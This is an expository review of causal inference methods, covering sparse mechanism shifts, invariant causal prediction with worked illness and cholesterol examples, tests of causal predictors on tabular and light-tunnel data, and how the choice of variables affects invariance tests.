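1. In each environment, independent component analysis separates the data into the noise terms of the latent variables, in an unknown order and with unknown signs. It also gives a row of weights for computing each noise term from the data.
2. The noise terms are put in the same order in every environment by comparing the shapes of their distributions.
3. Each row of weights is compared across environments. A row stays the same, apart from its sign, exactly when the corresponding latent mechanism stays the same.

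The third step works because each row combines one mechanism's coefficients with the inverse of G. That inverse is unknown but is the same in every environment, so any difference between the rows must come from the mechanism. The second step requires each noise term to keep the same distribution across environments, apart from its scale, and to have a different distribution from the other noise terms. At most one noise term may be Gaussian.

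The method needs only two environments and allows any number of mechanisms to change, so its results could in principle provide evidence against sparsity. But it needs a lot of data. With a million samples per environment, it identified the changed mechanisms perfectly in one family of random graphs with 5 or 10 latent variables. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed changes and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell to 0.87 with 20 latent variables and 0.61 with 40.

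Chen and colleagues then analysed 19,719 responses to a 50-question personality test, assuming five latent traits. They scored the change in each trait's row from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as a shift. Between men and women, two traits, which they identified as neuroticism and extraversion, scored about 0.63, and the other three scored below 0.08. This is a fairly clear case of sparse change. Between the United States and the United Kingdom, the scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so they concluded that nothing had shifted. But the threshold they used in simulations with ten or fewer latent variables was 0.2, which would have given two shifts between the countries. They raised it to allow for estimation error in real data, which is reasonable, but it means that the number of mechanisms counted as changed depends partly on the analyst's choice of threshold.

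### When every noise distribution changes

Widespread changes can also reveal causal structure. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) assume that the functions in a structural causal model stay fixed while the distribution of every noise term changes. They prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are then enough to identify the graph, however many variables it has.

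With two variables, let X₁ be equal to its noise S₁, and let X₂ := f(X₁, S₂). Write p⁰ for probability densities in the base environment and pᵉ for those in auxiliary environment e. As X₂ varies with X₁ fixed, the slope of log p⁰(x) − log pᵉ(x) is

(∂s₂/∂x₂) × (slope of log p⁰(s₂) − log pᵉ(s₂))

The first factor depends only on f, so it is the same for both auxiliary environments. Dividing one environment's slope by the other's cancels this factor, leaving a ratio that depends only on S₂ and is therefore independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ generally involves both noise terms, so it is not independent of X₂. This asymmetry shows which variable is the effect. The noise has to shift because if the distribution of S₂ never changed, both slopes would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

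If a mechanism is a conditional distribution, it changes whenever its noise distribution changes. Every mechanism therefore changes in Montagna and Locatello's setting, and Perry and colleagues' score would be useless there because all the conditionals would differ in every graph. Perry and colleagues let a changed mechanism change in almost any way, so they need other mechanisms to stay the same for comparison. Montagna and Locatello instead keep the functions fixed and let only the noise change, so each shift in the noise gives more information about the same function, and more widespread shifts are more informative.

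Their theorem also assumes that there are no loops or hidden common causes, and that the noise terms can be computed from the observed variables. One advantage over the sparsity assumption is that researchers can tell from the data when some noise terms have not shifted. So far, Montagna and Locatello have tested the method only on synthetic data. With 3,000 observations per environment, its error in ordering the variables rose from about 0.1 with 3 variables to 0.3 with 20, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Rival methods, which were designed for data from a single environment, did no better than random ordering.

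### Evidence outside simulations

Real data rarely come with a list of which mechanisms changed, so most applications assume sparsity instead of testing it. Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, analysed 85,851 responses to the World Values Survey, treating each country as an environment. Their model found three latent variables, which they labelled economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism, and the results suggested that the first two affect the third. The model's prior set the expected share of countries in which any given mechanism changes at only 10 per cent. The same three variables appeared without this prior, but Garg and colleagues say that the causal graph would then have been arbitrary. The causal conclusions depend on assuming that countries differ sparsely, so the survey can't be evidence that they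 do.

Comparing how well sparse and dense models fit the data doesn't settle the question either. Garg and colleagues also ran simulations with three latent variables and 12 environments, nine of which had one changed mechanism each. Although the true changes were sparse, a version of their model that let every mechanism change in every environment fitted the data better than the sparse version, because its extra freedom let it fit noise. The sparse version recovered the measurement model better, but its average error about which mechanisms had changed was still 26 per cent. Only 9 of the 36 possible changes had occurred, so answering "no change" every time would have given an error of 25 per cent.

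Failures of deployed prediction models may be a better source of evidence. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that looks for groups of people for whom a model has become much worse, then tests whether a shift in a few named variables explains the decline. The test can reject this explanation, so researchers could estimate how often sparse explanations are adequate by applying such tests to a large and fairly chosen set of failures.

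The answer matters in practice because some methods for estimating how a change affects a model's performance assume that only one mechanism changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares two such methods. One assumes a change in the population that the model serves, and the other assumes a change in the software that prepares its input data. Each was accurate when its assumption was right, but neither was accurate when both mechanisms changed together.

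### What counts as a small change

The hypothesis is about small changes in a distribution, so it needs a measure of size. If "small" means that few mechanisms changed, the hypothesis is true by definition. A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For two distributions with the same causal graph, the divergence between the joint distributions is the sum of the average divergences between their mechanisms. A total of 0.1 could come from one mechanism that changed by 0.1 or from ten that changed by 0.01 each. This sum is consistent with both cases, so the preference for the first has to come from knowledge of how changes arise.

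One such reason, from Bengio and colleagues, is that an agent usually finds it difficult to influence many causal variables at once. This is plausible when somebody moves an object or changes a setting, but much less convincing for differences between two countries whose laws, incomes and habits have diverged for centuries.

In a real system, probably no mechanism stays exactly the same. Garg and colleagues therefore revise the hypothesis to say that interventions "with non-negligible effects are sparse". In their experiments, a change must have a divergence of at least about 0.1 to count. If a yes-or-no variable starts with a 50 per cent chance of "yes", that chance must fall below about 29 per cent or rise above about 71 per cent. A shift from 50 to 65 per cent would not count, although it could matter a great deal to someone relying on the old figure.

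Perry and colleagues note that their method can work even when every mechanism changes, if only a few of the changes are large enough to detect. But larger samples make smaller changes detectable, so the same environments may seem to differ in only a few mechanisms in a small study and in many in a large one.

### Sparsity depends on variables and actions

Whether a change is sparse also depends on how we describe the system. Heating the weather stations is a sparse change if the variables are altitude and temperature, but not if they are the sum and difference of the two. Perry and colleagues suggest that the level of detail matters too. They expect sparse changes somewhere between the level of microscopic physical laws, where no mechanism changes, and a very coarse model with many unmeasured causes, where all of them may change.

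Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, start with actions instead of variables. They assume a set of elementary actions, meaning the simple things that someone can do to the system, and define causal direction from their effects. X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

- It changes P(X) and leaves P(Y given X) the same.
- It changes P(Y given X) and leaves P(X) the same.

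In one of their examples, a child releases a ball on a track, and a sensor further down measures the ball's speed. An older child may release the ball from higher up, which changes the distribution of starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the sensor does the reverse. To change the distribution of speeds without changing P(position given speed), someone would have to alter both the child's behaviour and the sensor, and match the two changes carefully. Position therefore causes speed, as we would expect.

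The definition gives stranger results for an urn of red and blue balls. Suppose the elementary actions are to swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and to add or remove a red ball. Swapping changes both counts but keeps their total fixed, so the number of red balls is still the total minus the number of blue ones. Adding or removing a red ball changes this relation but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, then, the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. If the actions added or removed blue balls instead of red ones, the causal arrow would point the other way. And if we described the urn by its total and its number of blue balls, each of the original actions would change only one variable, and we would not need an arrow.

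The causal direction can reverse even when the variables and actions stay the same. Janzing and Garrido Mejia imagine a hutch of rabbits and compare the total food eaten with the amount eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, so the amount per rabbit is the cause. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, so the total is the cause.

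On this account, an elementary action changes only one mechanism because we chose the causal graph to make that true. Sparsity is therefore partly a matter of definition, but it is still an empirical question whether a system's elementary actions fit any causal graph, and how many of them separate two environments. A factory that has replaced one sensor since last week is probably one action away from its earlier state, so an engineer has good reason to expect most of its other relations to hold. Someone who takes a model from one country's hospitals to another's has no such reason unless they know what differs between them.

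## How is invariance tested when the variables are given?

When researchers have measured the same variables in several environments, they can check which relations between them stayed the same. The mechanism shift score does this for every variable in a graph. Often, though, researchers care about only one variable, such as the severity of an illness, and want to know which of the others directly cause it.

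Peters and colleagues designed invariant causal prediction for this case. The method relies on the invariance of a target's relation to its full set of direct causes, and it has two steps:

1. Take every subset of the available predictors, including the empty set, and test whether the target's relation to that subset is the same in every environment. In a linear model, this means that the slopes are the same and the errors have the same distribution.
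2. Keep only the predictors that belong to every subset that passed.

Several subsets of predictors may pass the invariance test, and the analyst does not know which is the true set of causes. But if the true set is among them, any predictor in all of them must be a cause.

### A worked example

Let Y be the severity of an illness, X₁ a patient's exposure to its only measured cause, and X₂ the score for a symptom, with each variable measured from its average:

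X₁ := U₁

Y := 2X₁ + U_Y

X₂ := Y + U₂

In the first environment, all three noise terms have variance 1. In the second, U₁ and U₂ have variance 4, perhaps because exposure varies more there and the clinic measures the symptom less precisely. The mechanism for Y is the same in both. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions give these results:

| Predictors of Y | First environment | Second environment |
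|---|---|---|
| None | variance 5 | variance 17 |
| X₁ | slope 2, error variance 1 | slope 2, error variance 1 |
| X₂ | slope 0.83, error variance 0.83 | slope 0.81, error variance 3.24 |
| X₁ and X₂ | slopes 1 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 1.6 and 0.2, error variance 0.8 |

Only {X₁} passes, so the method correctly identifies X₁ as the cause. With X₂ alone, the slope hardly changes but the error variance almost quadruples, so a test that compared only slopes might wrongly accept {X₂}. With both predictors, the symptom's coefficient is smaller in the second environment because the symptom is a noisier sign of the illness there.

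If only the variance of U₁ changes, the subset {X₁, X₂} also passes, with slopes of 1 and 0.5 and an error variance of 0.5 in both environments. The method still gives the right answer, because X₁ is the only predictor in both accepted subsets. But the test covers only the environments tried, so anyone who uses both predictors because they passed is assuming that clinics will go on measuring the symptom equally well. If the variance of U₂ rises to 4 in a third environment, the formula X₁ + 0.5X₂ has a mean squared error of 1.25, compared with 1 for X₁ alone.

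If only the variance of U₂ changes, the distribution of Y stays the same, so the empty set and {X₁} both pass the test. These two subsets have no predictor in common, so the method identifies no causes. Changing an effect of the target can rule that effect out as a cause, but it does not help find the real causes.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset at most 5 per cent of the time, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that all the predictors the method selects are direct causes. The method can select a false cause only if the test rejects the true set of causes, because otherwise every predictor it selects belongs to that set. The analyst therefore doesn't need a stricter threshold to allow for the number of subsets, which is 8,192 for 13 predictors.

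The guarantee rests on three main assumptions:

- No environment changes the target's mechanism, including the distribution of its noise.
- No hidden variable affects both the target and its measured causes.
- The model has the right form, for example linear.

Not having to know what else changed between environments is a real advantage over methods that require a list of interventions.

However, the guarantee only limits false discoveries. A method that never identified any causes would also satisfy it, and invariant causal prediction usually identifies none when the environments are alike. More environments help because each one may rule out more of the wrong subsets. In linear models with Gaussian noise, a separate intervention on every predictor is enough to identify all the causes. A single intervention on one cause can be enough if every other cause has an arrow to it.

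If the assumptions are wrong, every subset may fail, and the method then returns no variables. It is worse if the true set fails and another subset passes. Peters and colleagues show that even in this case, under certain conditions, the method usually returns only direct or indirect causes of the target and not its effects.

In simulations with 100 kinds of random linear model, invariant causal prediction kept its rate of false discoveries to about 5 per cent or less, while every other method reached 40 per cent or more in some cases. But it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 cases, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

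### Evidence from genes

Peters and colleagues tested the method on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the altered strains as another, and held back the deletions needed to check each prediction. They counted a predicted effect of one gene on another as correct if deleting the first pushed the activity of the second into the top or bottom 1 per cent of its usual distribution. About 9.2 per cent of gene pairs meet this standard by chance.

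The method selected eight pairs that Peters and colleagues could check, and six were correct. Each of the four rival methods got at most two of its eight strongest predictions right. This is impressive because they thought the data probably violated their assumptions about linearity and hidden variables. But there were about nine million possible pairs, and the method gave no answer for nearly all of them. The results also depended on requiring at least one subset to fit the data reasonably well. With a looser requirement, the method selected 21 pairs, and nine were correct.

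Hidden variables can also leave the method without a result. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten highly active genes from another dataset, with one gene as the target, and all 512 subsets of the other nine failed the invariance test.

### When causal predictors are best

The usual argument for using causes to predict Y in a new environment, even when prediction is the only goal, is that they give the best protection against the worst case. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) prove a simple version of this result in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, extending an earlier proof for linear models.

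Suppose that Y := f(X) + U, where the noise U has mean zero, and that an opponent can fix all the predictors at any values a. A forecaster who uses some function g then has an expected squared error of

(f(a) − g(a))² + Var(U)

The causal predictor, g = f, has error Var(U) whatever the opponent does. Any other g differs from f somewhere, and the opponent can choose a point where they differ, so g's worst-case error is larger. The causal predictor is therefore the only minimax solution, meaning the only predictor that minimizes the worst-case error.

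In the illness example, the causal predictor 2X₁ always has an error of 1. If the opponent sets X₁ to 0 and X₂ to 10, the formula X₁ + 0.5X₂ has an error of 26.

These interventions are drastic because fixing the symptom by hand cuts its link to the illness, so it no longer carries any information about Y. If the symptom only becomes noisier, it still carries some. When U₂ has variance v, the formula with both predictors has an error of (1 + v)/4, which is lower than the causal predictor's error of 1 when v is less than 3. The causal predictor is best against arbitrary interventions, but it can easily do worse when the change is mild.

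It can also lose under large changes if some effect of the target has a stable mechanism. In an example from Kostin and colleagues, loosely based on skin cancer, Y has two causes and two symptoms, and all the noise terms have variance 1. Between the old and new environments, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, and the other symptom's mechanism stays the same. The expected squared errors in the new environment are:

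| Predictors | Error |
|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Both causes and both symptoms | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Using all the variables is best until t reaches about 1.22. After that, using the causes and the stable symptom together is best. Using the causes alone is never best, although someone who did not know which symptom was stable might reasonably do so.

The same example shows a risk of using invariant causal prediction to choose predictors. If only the first cause varied among the training environments, the method would select only that cause. The selection is causally correct, but when the second cause shifts, the error of a forecast from the first cause alone grows with t². The minimax result applies to the full set of causes, whereas the method guarantees only that the variables it selects are a subset of them.

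### Causal predictors on tabular data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested causal predictors on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others. They used published research to pick out the features that clearly cause the target, and a wider set that arguably do. For diabetes, for example, they counted 4 of the 25 features as clear causes: education, past smoking, sex and marital status.

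Models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in both old and new environments in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, causal models also lost significantly more accuracy than these models when moved to new environments, though one might expect them to lose less. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome. Five tasks included features that were probably effects of the target, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new environments every time.

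Automatic methods did not help. Invariant causal prediction selected any variables as causes in only one of the six tasks for which Nastl and Hardt report its results. Methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which learns an invariant representation instead of choosing among given variables, did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguable causes.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind, and that supporters of causal methods need to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. They do not think these results refute the theory.

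One reply is that the supposed causes were mislabelled. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked again at three of the datasets where causal models had done worst. Many of the features labelled as causes, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were the ones whose relation to the target changed most between environments, while for many of the other features that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or hidden variables affected both the features and the target.

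To allow for mistakes in labelling, Nastl and Hardt tried removing each cause in turn, adding single features to the arguable causes, and using 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set of features. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where models did better without the feature for the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause. These checks make it unlikely that one wrong label explains the results. They do not rule out missing causes, because they only used recorded features. The four features in the diabetes model are surely not all the causes of diabetes, so the minimax result does not apply to that model.

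The other reply is that the shifts were too mild. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations confirm that causal predictors come out ahead only after a strong shift. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a benchmark is a useful test only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new environments. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the all-feature model wins until the relation between the non-causal features and the target changes sign. (Their equation actually uses those features to produce the target, so the reversal is a change in the target's own mechanism, which the minimax result does not cover.)

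The shifts were probably too mild for causal predictors to outperform predictors that use all the features. But most of the 16 tasks came from a benchmark that researchers built specifically to study changes between environments. If even those changes were too mild, using all the features seems a sensible default unless there is a specific reason to expect a stronger shift. Any failure can also easily be blamed on a mild shift afterwards, so this explanation is useful only if someone can say beforehand how strong a shift will be.

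### Causal predictors in a light tunnel

Experimenters can make strong shifts on purpose. For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built a computer-controlled tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarisers, and sensors along its length. Physics and separate experiments leave little doubt about which variables affect which.

In one task, the researchers predicted the first light sensor's reading from the tunnel's other variables. The red, green and blue settings of the light source cause this reading. They fitted linear models with more and more predictors, then changed the light source, the sensor settings or the angle of a polariser. The model using only the three colour settings was the most stable across environments. Models with additional, non-causal variables were more accurate in training, but did worse wherever an intervention affected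 those variables directly or indirectly.

This result, from a real physical system, is what the theory predicts. But the experimenters knew the causes and chose the interventions, both of which were in doubt in the tabular tasks. Gamella and colleagues describe the tunnel as a sanity check and warn that success there may not carry over to more complex systems.

### A few labels from the new environment

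A forecaster who cannot tell in advance whether a shift will be mild or severe may still be able to collect a few labelled examples from the new environment. Kostin and colleagues study how many it takes to choose among candidate models that use different subsets of predictors. Let Δ be the gap in expected squared error between the best candidate and the next best. If the best one is accurate enough and data from the old environments are plentiful, the number of new examples needed to find it is roughly proportional to

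log(number of candidates) / Δ

There is also a minimum number of examples that depends on the number of features. Kostin and colleagues prove that the dependence on Δ is unavoidable. Even with two candidates and unlimited old data, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit of the better candidate from far fewer than 1/Δ examples.

In the skin cancer example, the gap in error between the all-feature model and the best invariant one is the difference between t²/9 and 1/6. When t is large, the gap is large, and a few examples are enough to show that the all-feature model has failed. When t is near 1.22, the two models are almost impossible to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one adds very little error. The difficult cases are the shifts between these two. In simulations of this example, four new examples were too few to rule out the bad candidates after a medium-sized shift, and eight gave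 markedly lower errors.

Causal knowledge still helps here because it shortens the list of candidates. But the forecaster no longer has to trust it completely, since the new examples can show that a supposedly invariant model predicts poorly.

### When the target's own mechanism changes

All these arguments for causal predictors assume that the target's mechanism stays the same. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) drops this assumption for targets that fall into classes, such as ill or healthy. It relies instead on an effect of the target that is still produced by the same mechanism.

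Suppose that in every hospital, among patients with a given level of exposure, those who are ill have an average symptom score of 6 and those who are healthy have an average of 2. A new hospital has no diagnoses yet, but its patients with that exposure have an average score of 3. If p is the share of them who are ill, then 6p + 2(1 − p) = 3, so p is 25 per cent. This calculation works even if that exposure causes illness much more or less often there than elsewhere.

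Goddard and Xiang call this partial invariance. The two averages of 6 and 2 are the invariant part, which the forecaster learns from the old hospitals. The average of 3 varies between hospitals, but the forecaster can estimate it without diagnoses. In simulations and on data from the light tunnel, their method consistently beat standard classifiers and the invariance-based methods they compared it with, including when the target's mechanism changed.

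The approach also has demanding requirements. With L classes, its main version needs L − 1 effects of the target whose mechanisms are the same everywhere, and those effects must respond differently to the different classes. The forecaster must also have measured the other causes of those effects. The forecaster can check across the old hospitals that ill patients average 6 and healthy ones 2, but checking this in the new hospital would require the missing diagnoses.

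## What happens to an invariance test when the variables are wrong?

The tests so far have taken the columns of the data as given. Suppose now that the analyst in the illness example has no separate records of exposure (X₁) and the symptom score (X₂), only of their sum and difference:

U = X₁ + X₂

V = X₁ − X₂

(U without a subscript is this sum, not a noise term.) The analyst loses no information, since X₁ is (U + V)/2 and X₂ is (U − V)/2, and the mechanism for the illness is the same as before. With unlimited data, the four regressions are now:

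| Predictors of Y | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | variance 5 | variance 17 |
| U | slope 0.64, error variance 0.55 | slope 0.61, error variance 1.76 |
| V | slope −1, error variance 2 | slope −1, error variance 8 |
| U and V | slopes 0.75 and 0.25, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.9 and 0.7, error variance 0.8 |

No subset passes, so invariant causal prediction finds no causes. An analyst who trusted the variables might well conclude, wrongly, that the illness works differently in the two environments. The invariant relation is still in the data. Regressing Y on the single quantity (U + V)/2 gives a slope of 2 and an error variance of 1 in both environments. The method misses it because it tests sets of columns, not particular weighted sums of them. Regressing on both U and V gives the same predictions as regressing on both X₁ and X₂, which also failed the test.

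In this example, only the right weighted sum of U and V has the same error variance in both environments, so an analyst who searched over weighted sums would find it. But the failed test doesn't indicate that this search is worth doing, because every subset would fail whether the illness had really changed or the mechanism was the same and the variables were wrong.

The results for V are more dangerous. V's slope is exactly −1 in both environments, so a test that compared only slopes would accept V, and the analyst might recommend raising it to reduce the illness. But one way to raise V is to increase exposure while suppressing the symptom, which makes the illness worse.

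Spirtes studies such redescriptions in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. In one example, two particles have independent positions P₁ and P₂, and an analyst describes them by C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. If each position has variance 1, C and D have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and nothing hidden causes both. An analyst who saw only C and D might look for a common cause that doesn't exist. Redescription can also turn a graph with one arrow into a graph with a loop. Spirtes knew of no discovery algorithm that was provably reliable for graphs with both loops and dependent noise terms.

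### Missing causes and stand-ins

Sometimes there really is a hidden common cause. Suppose that older people have more exposure and also become more severely ill, but nobody recorded age (A):

X₁ := A + U₁

Y := 2X₁ + A + U_Y

If A and both noise terms have variance 1, the regression of Y on X₁ has a slope of 2.5 and an error variance of 1.5. If the variance of U₁ rises to 4 in another environment, the slope falls to 2.2 and the error variance rises to 1.8. The test rejects X₁, even though the effects of exposure and age have not changed. Recombining the recorded columns cannot fix this, because none of them contains the missing information about age.

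A proxy, meaning a measurement that stands in for a cause, can make a test fail or pass wrongly. In the original example without age, suppose the clinics record the colour of a badge that darkens with exposure. If the badge reads X₁ plus noise of variance 1, the slope of Y on the reading is 1 in the first environment and 1.6 in the second, so the test fails. If the badge is perfectly accurate, the test passes and the analyst concludes that dark badges cause illness. This mistake stays hidden as long as the badge and the exposure agree in every environment. It can be detected if a clinic switches to a brand of badge that reads twice as high, because the slope there drops from 2 to 1. The more closely a proxy tracks a cause in the tested environments, the harder it is to detect with an invariance test.

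### Sums that hide opposite effects

From U and V together, an analyst can at least work out X₁. A single total does not allow this. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of cholesterol, which comes in two main kinds. LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol protects against it, but doctors at first measured only the total. In their invented figures, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other:

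| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The overall rate of heart disease is 48 per cent. A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could lower a patient's risk to 10 per cent or raise it to 80 per cent, depending on how it does so. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

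An invariance test may or may not detect the problem. In this population, 61 per cent of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease. If 60 per cent of a second population have high HDL and nothing else differs, 32 per cent of people with medium total cholesterol have heart disease there. The relation between total cholesterol and heart disease then fails the test, although HDL and LDL have the same effects in both populations. But if the second population has the same mixture of HDL and LDL as the first, the relation passes the test, and the analyst has no warning that a new diet could have the opposite effect.

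Randomised trials do not solve this problem either. One trial might find that medium cholesterol is safe on one diet, and another might find that it is dangerous on a different diet, but neither trial would show that the result depended on the diet. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) reports that real experiments with diets reached opposite conclusions about total cholesterol.

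Other effects of the components can sometimes show that a total is the wrong variable. Spirtes and Scheines add a second disease, which affects 90 per cent of people with high HDL and 20 per cent of people with low HDL. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 36 per cent of those with the second disease also have heart disease, compared with 77 per cent of those without it. If the risk of heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, these two figures would be equal.

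They also consider a version in which only total cholesterol affects heart disease. The chance of heart disease is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high, whatever the mixture. Total cholesterol is then a legitimate cause of heart disease, but setting it to medium still has an ambiguous effect on the second disease, which depends on HDL alone. Dong generalises this in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, arguing that whether an intervention on a variable is well defined depends on which effect we want to know about.

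### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

Most variables that scientists use are aggregates of something. Temperature summarises the motion of about 10²² molecules in a litre of gas, yet it is a useful causal variable. Rubenstein and colleagues give a condition for when a coarse model like this is consistent with a more detailed one. It involves two maps:

- τ turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse model, for example by taking an average.
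- ω turns each allowed intervention on the fine model into an intervention on the coarse model.

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if, for every allowed intervention i,

distribution of τ(fine variables) after i = distribution of coarse variables after ω(i)

We can intervene on the molecules and then compute the temperature, or intervene on the temperature directly, and get the same prediction. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that someone could carry it out. Finally, ω must preserve order. If we can carry out one intervention on top of another in the fine model, we must be able to do the same with their coarse counterparts. Otherwise the coarse model might imply that we have to undo the first intervention before making the second.

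With the original figures, total cholesterol fails this condition because two interventions produce the same total but different rates of heart disease. Averages sometimes satisfy it. Suppose two radiators heat two rooms. Each extra unit on the first radiator warms the nearer room by 3 degrees and the other room by 1, while each extra unit on the second warms both rooms by 2. Each radiator therefore adds 4 degrees in total per unit, so the average temperature depends only on the average setting. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averaging works in linear models of this kind if every cause has the same total effect. If one radiator added only 2 degrees in total, the effect of raising the average setting would depend on which radiator somebody turned up.

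Their proof covers setting both radiators, but not setting only one. If we fix one radiator while the other fluctuates, the average still fluctuates, so fixing one does not correspond to any hard intervention on the average. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) has a similar example, in which a coarse model replaces individual voters with the total votes of three groups. The coarse model is an exact transformation only if nobody intervenes on a single voter. U and V have the same problem in the illness example, because fixing the symptom score at zero fixes neither the sum nor the difference.

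So consistency depends on the set of interventions, much as invariance depends on the set of environments. A consistent model can correctly predict the effects of hard interventions even when its regressions are not invariant. In the example with age, leaving age out gives an exact transformation as long as nobody intervenes on age, because a model with dependent noise terms still gives the right effect of fixing exposure. But the regression of illness on exposure changed between environments, so the invariance test failed.

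Exactness is a strict requirement, and Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an exact but complicated one. Their condition also applies only to a coarse model that somebody has already proposed, and it does not determine which of several exact transformations to use. (Causal abstraction, which researchers use to compare neural networks with simpler algorithms, builds on the same idea.)

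### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning constructs the coarse variables by putting two detailed states in the same group if bringing about either has the same effect on the target. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed it for images that influence behaviour. In the first version of the cholesterol example, the method gives four groups for heart disease, so we need both HDL and LDL. In the second version, it gives three groups, which are exactly the three levels of total cholesterol. For the second disease, it gives two groups, high and low HDL.

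Ordinary data show which states occur together with an effect, but not which states produce it. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and the lamp in its cage is on in the mornings, when the pigeon is hungriest. In passive observation, pictures of the cage fall into four groups with different rates of pecking, depending on whether something red is present and whether the lamp is on. If an experimenter switches the lamp on or off, the rate of pecking stays the same, so there are only two causal groups, pictures with something red and pictures without.

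Chalupka and colleagues prove that, apart from rare coincidences, one can obtain the causal groups by merging observational groups, without splitting any. They call this the Causal Coarsening Theorem. Researchers can therefore learn the four observational groups from ordinary data and then run an experiment on one picture from each, instead of experimenting on every possible picture.

*Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016) applied causal feature learning to detailed measurements of wind and sea temperature along the equatorial Pacific. El Niño and La Niña, the region's warm and cold phases, emerged as groups even though the method had no information about when they had occurred. Grouping the temperature patterns alone did not find them, and neither did grouping the wind and temperature patterns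 together. This is good evidence that looking at the relation between two systems helps to find meaningful variables, but weaker evidence that the variables are causal, because nobody can experiment on the winds of the Pacific.

An invariance test can miss a real change if its variables are too detailed. Suppose researchers record 50 shades of red separately and show the pigeon each shade 20 times in each of two environments. If it pecks at scarlet 18 times in one environment and 14 times in the other, the difference could easily be chance. If the same drop occurs for every shade, the totals are 900 and 700 out of 1,000, and the change is obvious. A model with a separate entry for each shade also makes no prediction about a 51st shade, whereas a model with the single variable "red" does.

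The philosopher James Woodward's principle of proportionality is a rule for choosing how fine-grained a cause should be, given the effect. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* examines whether this rule ever recommends discarding small but real differences, as image compression does. Grouping causes strictly by their effects never discards such differences. If the pigeon pecks at scarlet 91 per cent of the time and at crimson 90 per cent, the two shades belong to different groups, although most researchers would want to merge them.

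The groups may also change from one environment to another. In the second version of the cholesterol example, the two mixtures with a medium total each gave a 30 per cent chance of heart disease. If one of them gave a 50 per cent chance in another population, total cholesterol would not be an adequate variable there.

### Does nature fix the right variables?

In the illness example, we knew that X₁ and X₂ were the right variables because the example began with them. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about how to justify the choice of variables when they aren't given. An object is grue if somebody has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it and it is blue. Every observed emerald is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that unobserved emeralds are green, and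 the second that they are blue. Grue is like a perfect proxy for green in the tested cases, but it matches green in none of the others.

Goodman argued that whether a definition has to mention observation, and so seems artificial, depends on which words we start with. Bleen is the reverse of grue, so observed bleen things are blue and unobserved ones are green. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen", and would find green artificial.

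Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, describes another popular reply, which is that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but it would not have been grue. This is close to a claim of invariance, since the colour stays the same when we change whether anyone looks. But the reply relies on knowing what unobserved emeralds are like, which the evidence was meant to establish.

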